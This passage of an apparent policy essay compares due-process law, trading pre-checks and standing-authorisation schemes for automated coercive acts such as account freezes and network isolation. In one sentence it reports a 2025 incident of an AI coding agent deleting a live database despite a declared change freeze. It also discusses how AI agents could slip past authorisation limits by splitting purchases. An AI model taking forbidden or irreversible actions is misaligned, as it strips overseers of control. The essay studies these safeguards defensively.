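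Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting in Zinermon, thought the Court should have followed Parratt because Burch had claimed only that the staff broke Florida's procedures, not that the procedures were inadequate. An agency could similarly argue that its policy was to stop payments only to ineligible people and that its program departed from that policy. This argument is less convincing for software than for hospital staff. If an employee breaks a written rule, colleagues may still follow it, but an agency whose program contains the wrong rule applies that rule in practice, whatever is in its policy manual.

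The agency could also cite *Daniels v. Williams* (1986), in which the Court overruled part of *Parratt* and held that an official's mere carelessness does not count as depriving someone of liberty or property. A bug may well result from carelessness, but the agency intends the program to stop payments, and the mistake concerns who should lose them. In *Parratt*, by contrast, nobody at the Nebraska prison had decided to take the hobby materials from anyone.

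If software errors are foreseeable, an agency can't justify later review by claiming that prior safeguards were impossible. It can still rely on the need for speed, which may be enough for a program that freezes stolen money in transit, even if its error rate is well known. Neither justification applies to a program that stops next month's benefit, so the agency needs to give notice and a chance to reply before it acts. Whether it must also hold an oral hearing of the kind Goldberg required depends on the Mathews factors.

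### Arrest and the 48-hour rule

Arrest is the closest older model for a fast coercive act that officials justify afterwards. The police can often arrest someone without a warrant if they have probable cause to suspect a crime. A suspect might run away or commit another offence while an officer looked for a magistrate.

These reasons apply only until the suspect is in custody. In *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), the Supreme Court struck down Florida procedures that let people spend 30 days or more in jail without a judge considering whether there was probable cause to hold them. The justices accepted an officer's judgment as enough for an arrest and a brief detention. After that, they reasoned, the grounds for doing without a magistrate "evaporate", and a suspect who stays in jail may lose a job and income. A judge therefore had to rule promptly on probable cause, though the hearing could be brief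 and one-sided.

Lower courts disagreed about what "promptly" meant. Riverside County in California allowed two days, excluding weekends and holidays, so someone could wait five days, or seven over Thanksgiving. In *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court set a general limit of 48 hours, weekends included. Within that time, a detainee who objects to a delay has to show that it was unreasonable, for example because the police were looking for evidence to justify the arrest after the fact. After 48 hours, the government has to prove that an emergency or other extraordinary circumstance caused the delay.

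Justice Antonin Scalia wanted a limit of 24 hours. The common law had required officers to take a suspect to a magistrate as soon as they reasonably could, and he found that courts that had studied the matter almost always thought a day was enough. The majority allowed 48 hours so that counties could combine the decision with other early hearings. Scalia objected that this made an innocent person wait in jail for the state's convenience. The majority's limit was not based on a measurement of how long the work takes, and the appeals court had found that Riverside needed no more than 36 hours.

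This is a form of later confirmation, so the suspect gets a decision without having to ask for one. An agency could apply the same rule to software by making every freeze expire after 48 hours unless an independent reviewer confirmed it. The Thai anti-scam centre that froze 2,004 accounts in a week would need about 25 full-time reviewers if each case took half an hour.

The comparison with arrest has a limit, though. A police officer considers the individual case before making an arrest and can later explain to a judge what happened. An automatic freeze may rest only on a score, in which case the reviewer has to make the officer's judgment as well as the judge's. The number of officers also limits how many people the police can arrest in a day, while software can freeze every account that crosses a threshold, so reviewers may face sudden surges of cases that a court rarely sees. A 48-hour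 rule makes sense only if the agency has enough reviewers to handle a surge or slows the software when they fall behind.

### Delay and repayment for property

The Court has tolerated much longer delays for property. In August 1998, Los Angeles towed Edwin David's car from a no-parking zone. He paid $134.50 to get it back and asked for a hearing to recover the money, because he thought trees had hidden the sign. The city held the hearing 27 days after the towing and rejected his claim. A federal appeals court ruled that he should have had a hearing within five days, and perhaps within 48 hours, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling.

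In *City of Los Angeles v. David* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the Mathews factors and reversed that ruling. David had his car back, so he had lost only the use of some money for a few weeks, and the city could compensate him with interest. It is usually simple to determine whether someone parked illegally, and a month's delay was unlikely to make the answer less accurate. The city held more than 1,000 such hearings a year and had to arrange for the officer who ordered each tow to attend. The justices thought a strict deadline would be burdensome, although 1,000 hearings a year is only about four per working day.

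Los Angeles already gave hearings within 48 hours to people who could not afford the fees, about 5% of the total. This is also a sensible way to organise reviews of automated acts. Most customers can manage for a week if an agency holds one suspicious payment. Those who can't reach their wages need an answer the next day, and asking customers whether they have other money would identify many of them.

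Owners waited far longer in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Culley v. Marshall* (2024). Halima Culley had lent her car to her son, and Lena Sutton had lent hers to a friend. In February 2019, police in Alabama found drugs in both cars, arrested the drivers and took the cars. Within two weeks, Alabama went to court to keep the cars through civil forfeiture, which lets a state permanently take property connected to a crime. Both women were innocent owners and got their cars back, Sutton after 15 months and Culley after 20.

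They argued that they should have had an early hearing on whether the state could keep the cars while the cases went on. The Court disagreed, six to three. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the Constitution requires a timely forfeiture hearing but not a separate hearing before it. Whether a hearing is timely depends on the length of the delay, the reason for it, whether the owner asked for a faster hearing and whether the delay harmed the owner's case. Culley took six months to respond to the state's complaint and another year to raise the defence that won, so her 20-month wait is poor evidence of how long a more active owner would have waited in Alabama.

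Kavanaugh allowed police to seize a car before a hearing because its owner could hide or destroy it, whereas the government must normally hold a hearing before it seizes a house. Money in a bank account can disappear much faster than a car, so this reasoning strongly supports an immediate freeze. It does not support stopping a future benefit payment without notice, since the agency still has the money.

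He also rejected the comparison with arrest. Culley and Sutton wanted a hearing with witnesses and a chance to prove their innocence, which is more than the brief check that a judge gives an arrest within 48 hours. But under the ruling, the owner of a seized car may wait many months for any decision about it, while a person in jail gets a neutral decision within two days. *Culley v. Marshall*, a page by the Constitutional Accountability Center, which filed a brief supporting the owners, notes that people may be unable to get to work, school or medical appointments in the meantime.

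Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but questioned modern forfeiture as a whole. Police departments often keep the proceeds, and some reportedly concentrate on small sums because owners won't spend more than the property is worth to recover it. Delay can also persuade innocent people to pay a fee to end the case. A bank that freezes an account doesn't keep the balance, but a customer with $80 in the account has the same reason to give up. Gorsuch also thought the Mathews test was meant for government benefits and should not decide cases about private property. If more justices took that view, courts would judge an account freeze mainly by whether governments could historically do something similar.

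Even a prompt hearing is of limited use if it can't make up for the loss. Powell assumed that back pay would give Eldridge full relief. In his Mathews dissent, Justice William Brennan pointed out that a lender had foreclosed on the family's home after the benefits stopped. Creditors had also repossessed their furniture, leaving Eldridge, his wife and their children to sleep in one bed. Similarly, an agency that releases a frozen account returns the balance, but doesn't refund late fees or restore a lost tenancy.

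In Parratt, the Court accepted a remedy without a jury trial or punitive damages because that remedy could cover the value of the lost materials. *Parratt v. Taylor*, a law review article named after the case, adds that the ruling sent many civil rights claims to state courts and claims tribunals, where state immunities and defences apply. "Full relief" in these cases can therefore mean much less than restoring someone's life to what it was. An agency that wants to rely on later review should at least pay for the foreseeable costs of its mistakes.

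### Automated decisions under data-protection law

European data-protection law applies to private banks as well as governments. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. Freezing someone's only account would probably qualify, but holding a single payment for an hour might not.

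The European Union's Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. Its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment concerned a German credit agency whose scores lenders used to decide on loans. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

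The exceptions to Article 22 of the GDPR allow a good deal of later review, although the article appears to require human involvement before the act. An organisation may automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must be able to bring in a human, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards, and the GDPR's preamble mentions fraud prevention as a possible purpose for such a law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations rely on the contract exception even if a human could make the same decision.

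Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most of the legal grounds for using personal data. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

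Unlike American due process, the British rules don't require an organisation to show that it had to act quickly. It can automate a decision that could have waited a month, although public bodies must still meet the common law's standards of fairness. The Act's safeguards also include no deadline comparable to the 48 hours for arrests. Data-protection law compensates people for breaches of its rules, so someone whose bank followed the rules but froze the wrong account may get nothing under that law.

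The Act's rules for the police come closer to the arrest model. The police can withhold the usual safeguards when, for example, telling a suspect about an automated decision would harm an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, even though the suspect has not complained. But unlike an arrested person in the United States, the suspect has to rely on the police to review their own decision.

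## The case for automatic checks before each act: financial trading

The argument over asking first or reviewing later has largely been about how long a person takes, because magistrates, hearing officers and the reviewers of a frozen account are all people. Since 2011, every order that a broker sends to an American stock exchange has had to pass a set of tests first. Software runs these automatic pre-checks, and the fastest versions take less than a millionth of a second. If they work, the second premise of the paralysis-or-exemption dilemma is false, because approval doesn't have to come from a person.

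The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, adopted this requirement in November 2010 as Rule 15c3-5. Only registered brokers can join an American exchange, but many had begun to let customers such as hedge funds send orders under the broker's name. In the riskiest version, called "naked" access, orders went straight to the exchange with no filter. The SEC (2010) cited an estimate that naked access made up 38% of daily trading in American shares, though one broker told it the figure could be as low as 10%.

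Trading programs can place 1,000 orders a second. The SEC gave the example of a program that malfunctions and keeps ordering 300 shares at $20 each. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A person who has to notice a fault, understand it and stop it would do well to respond within two minutes, so the SEC wanted the checks to come before the trade.

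### One order through the rule

Suppose a hedge fund's program sends its broker an order to buy 2,000 shares at $2 each. The broker has already looked into the fund's business, finances and trading habits, and given it a credit limit of $1 million. The broker's software tests the order and rejects it if it fails any test.

One test adds the order to everything else the fund has outstanding and compares the total with the credit limit. When a broker trades for itself, the test uses a limit on the broker's own capital instead. The software has to count orders when they are placed, even if they haven't been filled. One firm had asked to count only completed trades, either during the day or after the market closed. The SEC refused because a fast program can build up an enormous exposure before the first count. It did let brokers discount unfilled orders by the share that normally go unfilled,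 since some strategies cancel most of their orders. A broker can also split the $1 million limit into $200,000 for each of five exchanges, but it can't move an unused part from one exchange to another.

Another test covers price and size. In an example close to the SEC's own, a typing slip could turn the order into one for 2 shares at $2,000 each. Both versions cost $4,000, so the credit test gives the same result for both, but a comparison with the current market price catches the mistake immediately.

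The software also checks for duplicate orders. This is harder, because some strategies deliberately send many similar orders, and brokers complained that they didn't know which ones to treat as duplicates. The SEC told them to consider the type of customer and its trading history.

Finally, the software checks legal restrictions, such as whether the exchange has halted trading in the share and whether the fund may trade that kind of security. If the fund were selling short, which means selling borrowed shares, someone would first need reasonable grounds to believe it could borrow the shares. A program can't easily judge whether those grounds are reasonable, but it can check for a record that someone has made the judgment.

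An order that passes the checks goes to the exchange. A rejected order never reaches the market, and the fund can correct and resubmit it. No person looks at the order in either case.

### Who controls the limits

Nobody looks at individual orders, so it matters a great deal who sets the limits. The rule puts the checks under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Only the broker can decide to change them, and its staff must be able to watch them working in real time. The fund may add stricter limits of its own. But the broker can't rely on software that the fund designed, built or maintains, because the SEC thought customers would then in effect "police themselves". The broker can buy software from an independent company or use an exchange's tools, provided it investigates whether they work instead of relying on the supplier's assurances.

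An exception applies to customers that are themselves registered brokers. If such a customer knows the final investor better, the first broker can hand some of the legal checks over to it by written contract, such as checking which securities that investor may trade. The first broker can't hand over the credit and price tests, and it remains responsible for the result.

Justice Jackson wanted a magistrate to approve searches because a detective is too keen to find a crime. The SEC had a similar worry about hedge funds, but it gave the job of checking their orders to brokers, which are far from neutral. A broker may have to pay if its customer can't, so it has a good reason to stop a ruinous order. But it also earns money from the customer's trading, which gives it a reason to keep the limits loose. When a broker trades for itself, the same firm runs both the trading program and the check.

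The rule deals with this partly by requiring the broker to review at least once a year whether its controls work. The broker's chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Some firms wanted a risk or compliance officer to sign instead, but the SEC insisted on the chief executive so that the most senior person would take responsibility. It expected the job to take only about five hours a year. These duties are still in force. PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025) describes a July 2025 notice in which the SEC sought comments on continuing the record-keeping requirements without adding any.

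### The added delay

Many trading firms objected that even a tiny delay would hurt them. One told the SEC that sending orders through a broker's checks would make some small firms' algorithms useless. Another thought that requiring software independent of the customer "could destroy the business model" of some options traders. Others predicted that small firms would leave the market, making it harder for everyone to buy and sell.

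The SEC accepted that the rule would probably add delay, raise costs and reduce trading, and might push some small firms out, but decided that preventing a disorderly market was worth more. It noted that the ban on unfiltered access applied to every broker, large or small. That is a fairly good answer to firms that compete on speed, since a delay that slows them all equally doesn't change which is fastest, but a weaker one to a firm that can't afford the fastest checks. The SEC estimated the first-year cost at about $114 million for 1,375 brokers, or roughly $83,000 each, while some firms expected to pay from $500,000 to more than $2 million a year.

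The delay has since become very small. Flanagan's *Hardware Speeds Pre-Trade Risk* (2012) reported that suppliers were moving the checks onto FPGAs, chips that engineers can configure for one task. A-Team Insight reports that the broker Lime put its system's delay at under 250 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) in each direction, and WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed Launches CME-Certified Ultra-Fast FPGA* gives under 60 nanoseconds for another product. These figures come from the sellers, and the two products may not run the same tests. But checking at this speed is now routine. *FinHardBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models design trading hardware, lists risk checking as a standard step just before a program sends its order, on chips that work in less than a microsecond.

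The fastest firms on Eurex respond to the market in under 2.83 microseconds. A check of 250 nanoseconds would add about 9% to that, and one of 60 nanoseconds about 2%. A chip that takes 60 nanoseconds per check could run nearly four million checks in sequence in the time a person needs to press a button. Latency and throughput are therefore more or less solved for trading, but it is still unclear which wrongful acts such a check can detect.

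### What waits until after the trade

The SEC required automatic checks before an order goes out for rules that a broker can comply with only at that stage, such as a trading halt. It did not expect software to recognise every violation, and brokers look for fraud and manipulation afterwards. In a wash sale, for instance, someone trades with themselves to make a share look popular. Each order may have an ordinary price and size, and the offence depends on how the orders fit together and what the trader intended. Exchanges therefore report every trade immediately to the broker's surveillance staff, who can stop suspicious trading but may take as long as the facts require to investigate.

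So even in trading, approval before the act covers only part of what can go wrong. Relying on after-the-fact review for the rest is tolerable partly because regulators can fine a manipulator and the victims have lost only money.

### Price bands, halts and cancelled trades

Checks on one firm's orders can also miss the damage that many acceptable orders do together. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell more than 5% within minutes and recovered shortly afterwards, in what became known as the flash crash. According to the joint report by the staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, a large mutual fund had started an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast traders began passing the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so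 the algorithm sold faster. The futures exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

The fund was allowed to sell and intended to, so a test for mistaken orders would probably have let the sale through. A price limit might have helped, but the fund had chosen not to set one. The pause applied to the whole market and was far too short for anyone to study what was happening, but it gave other traders' programs time to return with offers to buy.

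Since 2013, American exchanges have used price bands for individual shares. Software calculates a band around the average price of the past five minutes, 5% either way for most large companies during most of the day, and prevents trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Exchanges also stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% during the day, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% limit stopped the market four times in March 2020.

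Halts can also do harm. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to price a fund when they couldn't trade the shares in it. Safeguards that each made sense for a single share together caused a small case of paralysis.

A kill switch cancels all outstanding orders from one firm or program and blocks new ones, while everyone else carries on trading. It can't undo completed trades, and a person or software has to trigger it.

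Exchanges can cancel trades that are clearly erroneous, which usually means the price was too far from a reference price. In September 2008, mistaken orders from one firm briefly cut Google's share price by as much as 93%, and many trades had been cancelled by the end of the day. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from the shares' earlier prices. But cancellation can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Someone who bought in the crash and quickly sold at a normal price might lose the cheap purchase but still have to deliver the shares. Exchanges therefore cancel trades only at extreme prices and leave most bad trades in place.

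### The European rules

The European Union has required similar checks since 2018. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a non-binding guide from the EU's markets regulator, lists five that firms must normally apply to every order from an algorithm:

- a price collar, which rejects orders too far from the market price;
- a maximum value for an order;
- a maximum number of shares or other units;
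- a maximum number of messages to the exchange;
- a throttle, which switches a strategy off after it has run a set number of times.

After a throttle stops a strategy, a designated member of staff has to restart it. Leaving the restart to a person is sensible because, unlike the automatic stop, it doesn't usually have to be fast.

ESMA also distinguishes soft blocks, which are essentially warnings that a trader can override, from hard blocks, which a trader can't override. Changing a hard block's limits requires the firm's risk and compliance staff. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created a basket worth $444 billion. Hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it, but the trader dismissed the soft warnings without having to read them all, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before he cancelled the order. Share prices in the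 Nordic countries fell sharply. ESMA and national regulators later examined how well firms' checks worked, and found that most firms had them but ran them in different ways that were not always robust.

Some European firms have a trader authorise orders before they go out, but these rules still apply to them. ESMA treats such trading as algorithmic, because an algorithm has still chosen the price, timing or quantity. The trader's approval can supplement the automatic checks but can't replace them.

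In the briefing, ESMA also advises firms to consider retesting AI trading programs when they retrain them, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a significant change that nobody has tested. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI trading as high-risk, but its list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Rule 15c3-5 had applied for about a year when Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for roughly a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software error. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, gives the details.

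Knight's program SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter that stopped it once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new scheme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. It wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers that ran SMARS but missed the other, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work.

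The scheme began on 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once trading started, orders carrying the reused flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, it kept buying and selling to fill customer orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. Knight's technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers then began running Power Peg as well.

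In 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold short. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%, so other investors paid or received distorted prices. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades in only six stocks.

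Knight ran most of its automatic checks on orders before the point where the error arose. Its other systems tested customers' orders before they reached SMARS, and there was nothing wrong with those 212 orders at that stage. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check on what came out of SMARS, such as a comparison between the orders entering and leaving it. SMARS did have a price limit, but it did not apply to orders that, like these, arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.

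Knight also had no automatic way to stop orders when the whole firm's exposure passed a limit. The unexplained trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to any control that could stop orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would have taken effect in roughly one second. Instead, senior staff watched the account on a monitoring screen that didn't show the limits or sound an alarm, and that fell behind when trading was heavy.

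The yearly review failed as well. Knight's first assessment mostly listed its existing controls and did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls did comply, and he didn't notice the difference. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its desks traded using data left over from a test. It fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems had similar ones. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* puts the penalty at $12 million, under 3% of what Knight lost in the SMARS malfunction.

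Supporters of automatic checks can reasonably cite Knight as evidence, because the rule already required the checks that would have stopped the losses. But Knight hadn't installed them despite the rule, and a year of reviews hadn't revealed that they were missing. The SEC also pointed out that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. A person would have had to approve one software change, which takes minutes, rather than millions of orders.

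A check can also fail because its limits are too loose. In 2016 Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million to settle SEC charges that it had caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014 by setting its limits too high to be effective. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, it allowed orders of up to 5 million shares, around 63 times the daily volume. Firms have a reason to prefer loose limits, since tight ones can block profitable orders. A regulator that asks only whether a limit exists will miss this problem, so it also needs to ask how often the limit rejects orders and test it with orders that should fail.

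### From orders to coercive acts

Trading differs from coercion in whether people consent and in what they can lose. Both differences make automatic checks easier in trading, but they affect how much protection people deserve more than whether software can provide it. Traders choose to enter a market whose rules include rejected orders and cancelled trades. Bank customers also sign terms and conditions, but few people can manage without an account, and someone who receives a benefit has hardly agreed to lose it by mistake. A bad trade loses money, while wrongly disconnecting a hospital device may kill a patient, which is a reason to check the disconnection more carefully.

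A more serious difference is that a bad order often looks wrong, whereas a wrongful freeze usually looks just like a justified one. A bad order may have an absurd price, be far too large, or repeat an order placed a moment earlier. The woman who sold her car moved money exactly as a money mule would. No limit on amounts could tell the two apart, because the difference is whether there was a car. The law on force and seizure has many conditions of this kind, including probable cause, necessity and reasonable suspicion, which depend on facts and judgment.

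Rejection also does more harm in coercive systems than in trading. A trader can usually correct a rejected order and send it again a moment later, losing at most an opportunity. If a check wrongly rejects a freeze, the stolen money may be gone. The people who set limits for coercive systems therefore can't simply make them strict and accept many false alarms.

Many coercive acts also have limits that software can check, even when the main question is one of judgment. Software can test whether a British bank's hold on a payment has lasted longer than 72 hours, or whether a Medicaid agency sent its notice at least ten days before ending someone's coverage. It can block the disconnection of any device on a hospital's list of life-critical equipment. Just as a broker's software can check for a record that someone has located shares to borrow, an agency's software can check for a signed order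 before it stops a payment. This check would not establish whether the order was justified, but it would prevent the agency's software from stopping a payment without one. Writing such checks is a much smaller task than turning a whole body of law into software.

Of the checks used in trading, throttles probably transfer best. Malaysian authorities froze about 380 accounts a day in 2025. If a program made the freezes, a limit of 1,000 a day would stop a coding error from freezing 100,000 accounts in an hour, and would rarely interfere otherwise. A similar limit on McAfee's antivirus program, applied to the total across all its customers, might have confined the faulty update to a small fraction of the computers it disabled.

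But a sudden surge can also mean that the system is working correctly. When ransomware spreads through a network, security software may need to cut off 500 computers in a minute, and a throttle set for ordinary days would stop it while the ransomware was still spreading. A trading firm can nearly always stop and wait for a member of staff, but a hospital under attack may not be able to. The hospital could set a separate, higher limit for office computers, which are easy to reconnect. Or it could have the throttle alert a person, who would make one decision about the whole batch.

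Numerical limits catch almost none of the mistakes that arrive at a normal rate. The imaginary program that froze 900 criminals' accounts and 999 honest ones would pass every test of size, frequency and duplication if it spread the freezes over a few months. To catch this kind of error, the agency needs the equivalent of a broker's surveillance staff, who review what happened and hear from the people affected.

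An agency might try to do better with a second program that judges each case, much as developers now use automatic checks on AI agents. But the check may share the error of the system it checks. When Knight's desk traded on old test data in 2011, a checking program that read the same data would have found nothing wrong with the desk's prices. Suppose a system makes 100 wrongful freezes, and a checking program would catch 90 of them if its errors were unrelated to the system's. If 40 of the freezes result from a faulty record that both programs use, the checker passes all 40 and catches 90% of the other 60, so it catches 54 wrongful freezes instead of 90.

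ESMA addresses part of this problem by requiring a broker that gives customers electronic access to keep its checks separate from the customers' own. An agency could go further by having a different team write the checking program and giving that program different data, such as the vehicle register when someone claims to have sold a car. This costs more and takes longer than comparing two numbers on a chip, but it is still much faster than a check by a person. It doesn't help when the deciding fact isn't in any database.

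## The case for approving classes of acts in advance

A broker that sets a hedge fund's credit limit under Rule 15c3-5 in effect approves every order within it. Standing authorisation applies the same idea to coercive acts. An accountable person decides in advance which acts a machine may take, against whom, within what limits and until when. Acts within those terms go ahead at once, and staff audit them afterwards. Any other act waits for a person to decide, or the machine can't do it at all.

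Approving classes of acts in advance rejects the first premise of the paralysis-or-exemption dilemma, that every act needs its own approval. It also moves the human decision to a time when nobody is in a hurry. A hospital manager who decides in March which computers the security software may cut off can ask the wards what they need and test how to reconnect the computers. An analyst who gets an alert at three in the morning can do neither. But whoever approves a class in advance decides without knowing the particular cases. Someone who approves a class of account freezes can't know that one customer's large deposit will come from selling her car.

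### The action envelope

Ghanem calls the approved class of acts an "action envelope". It is meant for security decisions that can't wait, such as slowing down a burst of login attempts or quarantining a computer that is sending data to an attacker. If the organisation can't reverse an urgent act within a tolerable time, the machine is not allowed to perform it, even if an attack could then succeed.

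Ghanem relies on reversibility because machines might not follow instructions. In 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a live database even though its users had declared a freeze on changes, but a stored copy preserved the data.

The proposal gives people three separate jobs. Operators approve individual acts that fall outside the envelope. Supervisors watch the acts inside it, can veto them in real time, and audit a sample. An accountable owner, who must be independent of the team that builds or runs the software, sets the envelope and answers for the results. When reviewers fall behind, Ghanem would have the owner widen the envelope and record that decision under the owner's name, instead of shortening each review.

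Ghanem's detailed rules are looser than the general principle. They allow an urgent act if it is reversible or if an independent check, preferably not another AI model, can verify that it is right. An irreversible act could qualify. That may be reasonable for deleting a file that exactly matches known malware, but few coercive acts have such a clear test. An agency that freezes accounts would do better to require reversibility every time.

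*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) offers a simple table for recording such decisions. Each row covers one kind of work, such as removing fraudulent emails from staff mailboxes. It records how independently the software may act, who answers for it, where a person can intervene, what harm remains possible, and which events or date will reopen the decision. Many organisations have nothing like this. Zeltser cites a 2026 survey in which 39% said their use of AI for security was informal, with no policy.

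### Clauses that software can evaluate

Written terms achieve little if the software can act outside them. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose enforcing them through what they call the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. It covers AI agents of all kinds, including ones that negotiate and buy things. An organisation enters each agent in an independent registry, which links it to a person or company legally responsible for it. People then set out the agent's authority in a legal document written both in ordinary language and in clauses that software can evaluate.

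Before each act, a component called the legal interlock tests the act against these clauses. It can allow the act, deny it or escalate it to a named person. It can also forward the question to a central system when the answer depends on information it doesn't hold, such as a running total across several agents. If the named person approves an escalated act, the interlock carries out only that act.

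In one sample authorisation, an agent may negotiate and buy data licences worth up to 50,000 Australian dollars until the end of 2026. It can delegate authority to another agent, but never more than it has. If it loses contact with the central system, it can work from its last copy of the rules for a set time, after which its authority shrinks or ends. This would matter in a hospital, where an attack may cut the security software off from its human supervisors.

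The architecture combines standing authorisation, in which people approve a class of acts, with an automatic pre-check, in which software tests whether each act belongs to that class. Like other automatic pre-checks, it has difficulty with conditions such as reasonable suspicion. Blycha and colleagues allow an AI model to interpret such clauses, but any component that learns may only narrow what the clauses permit.

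The architecture's acknowledged limits include drafting, participants who stay outside the framework, the human interface and use in defence. It still needs a formal specification, an analysis of possible attacks, empirical validation and a simulation to compare different set-ups. It is too early to say how many wrongful acts the architecture would stop.

A further difficulty is that if the 50,000-dollar limit applies to each purchase, an agent could make a hundred purchases of 49,000 dollars without breaking it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and identified two main unresolved gaps, which were limits on what separately permitted actions may add up to and enforcement while the agent is running. Blycha and colleagues do provide for ceilings on whole groups of agents. A limit on the total is probably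 the most important term in an authorisation for coercive acts, because one error can repeat thousands of times.

### A standing authorisation for a hospital

Imagine a hospital with 1,200 workstations, 800 in offices and ten on each of its 40 wards. It wants its security software to cut off infected computers without asking, but with tighter terms than the simple switch to active mode in the Dordogne. The authorisation might look like this:

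| Term | Setting |
| --- | --- |
| Owner | The chief operating officer, who does not run the security team |
| Permitted act | Cutting a workstation off from the network, except for the connection that staff use to release it |
| Grounds | Rapid encryption of files, or contact with a server on a list of known criminal servers |
| Excluded machines | Medical devices, patient-record servers, one emergency workstation on each ward, and any computer that staff have not reconnected successfully in a test |
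| Hourly cap | 200 office workstations and 40 ward workstations, with no more than three on any ward |
| At the cap | The software stops acting on that group and calls the on-call manager |
| Expiry | Each isolation ends after four hours unless an analyst extends it, and the whole authorisation ends after 90 days |
| Audit | Someone outside the security team reviews every isolation on a ward and a random 30 of the others each quarter |

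The exclusions partly follow Ghanem, who would let software automatically isolate a live machine only where the organisation has tested automatic restoration. Ghanem also leaves physical systems out of the framework because their effects are often irreversible. If the software flags an infusion pump, it alerts an engineer and a nurse, who decide together whether to disconnect it. Leaving the pump connected is also risky, so the hospital should put such devices on a separate part of the network beforehand.

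One night, ransomware reaches 260 office computers and 30 ward computers, no more than three on any one ward. The security software cuts off all 30 ward computers and 200 of the office computers, then calls the manager, who makes a single decision about the other 60. If she takes six minutes, the ransomware can spread from those 60 in the meantime.

A month later, a faulty update makes the software treat every workstation as infected. It cuts off 240 of them, a fifth of the total, then reaches its cap and has to wait for the manager. Every ward still has at least seven working computers. Without the wait, the count would reset and the software could cut off another 240 an hour later.

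Halving the office limit would reduce the damage from the faulty update to 140 computers, but it would leave 160 infected ones connected during the attack. The hospital can't predict which emergency will come first, so it should base the limit on how many computers it can do without for an hour, which it knows roughly.

Automatic expiry returns a wrongly isolated computer to its user even if nobody complains. It would also return an infected one, so an analyst has to review each case within four hours. That is easy on an ordinary day, but after the ransomware attack, 230 half-hour reviews would occupy about 29 analysts for the full four hours. The hospital would have to extend most of the isolations in bulk and review them over the following days.

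The audit sample is better at finding common faults than rare ones. Suppose the software isolates 300 office workstations in a quarter. If 30 of these isolations were wrong, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one wrong isolation. If only three were wrong, in line with the error rate that Microsoft's figures imply for its own software, the chance would be about 27%. Reviewing all 300 would take only 150 hours, so this hospital has little need to sample, though a bank that blocks thousands of cards a day might need to.

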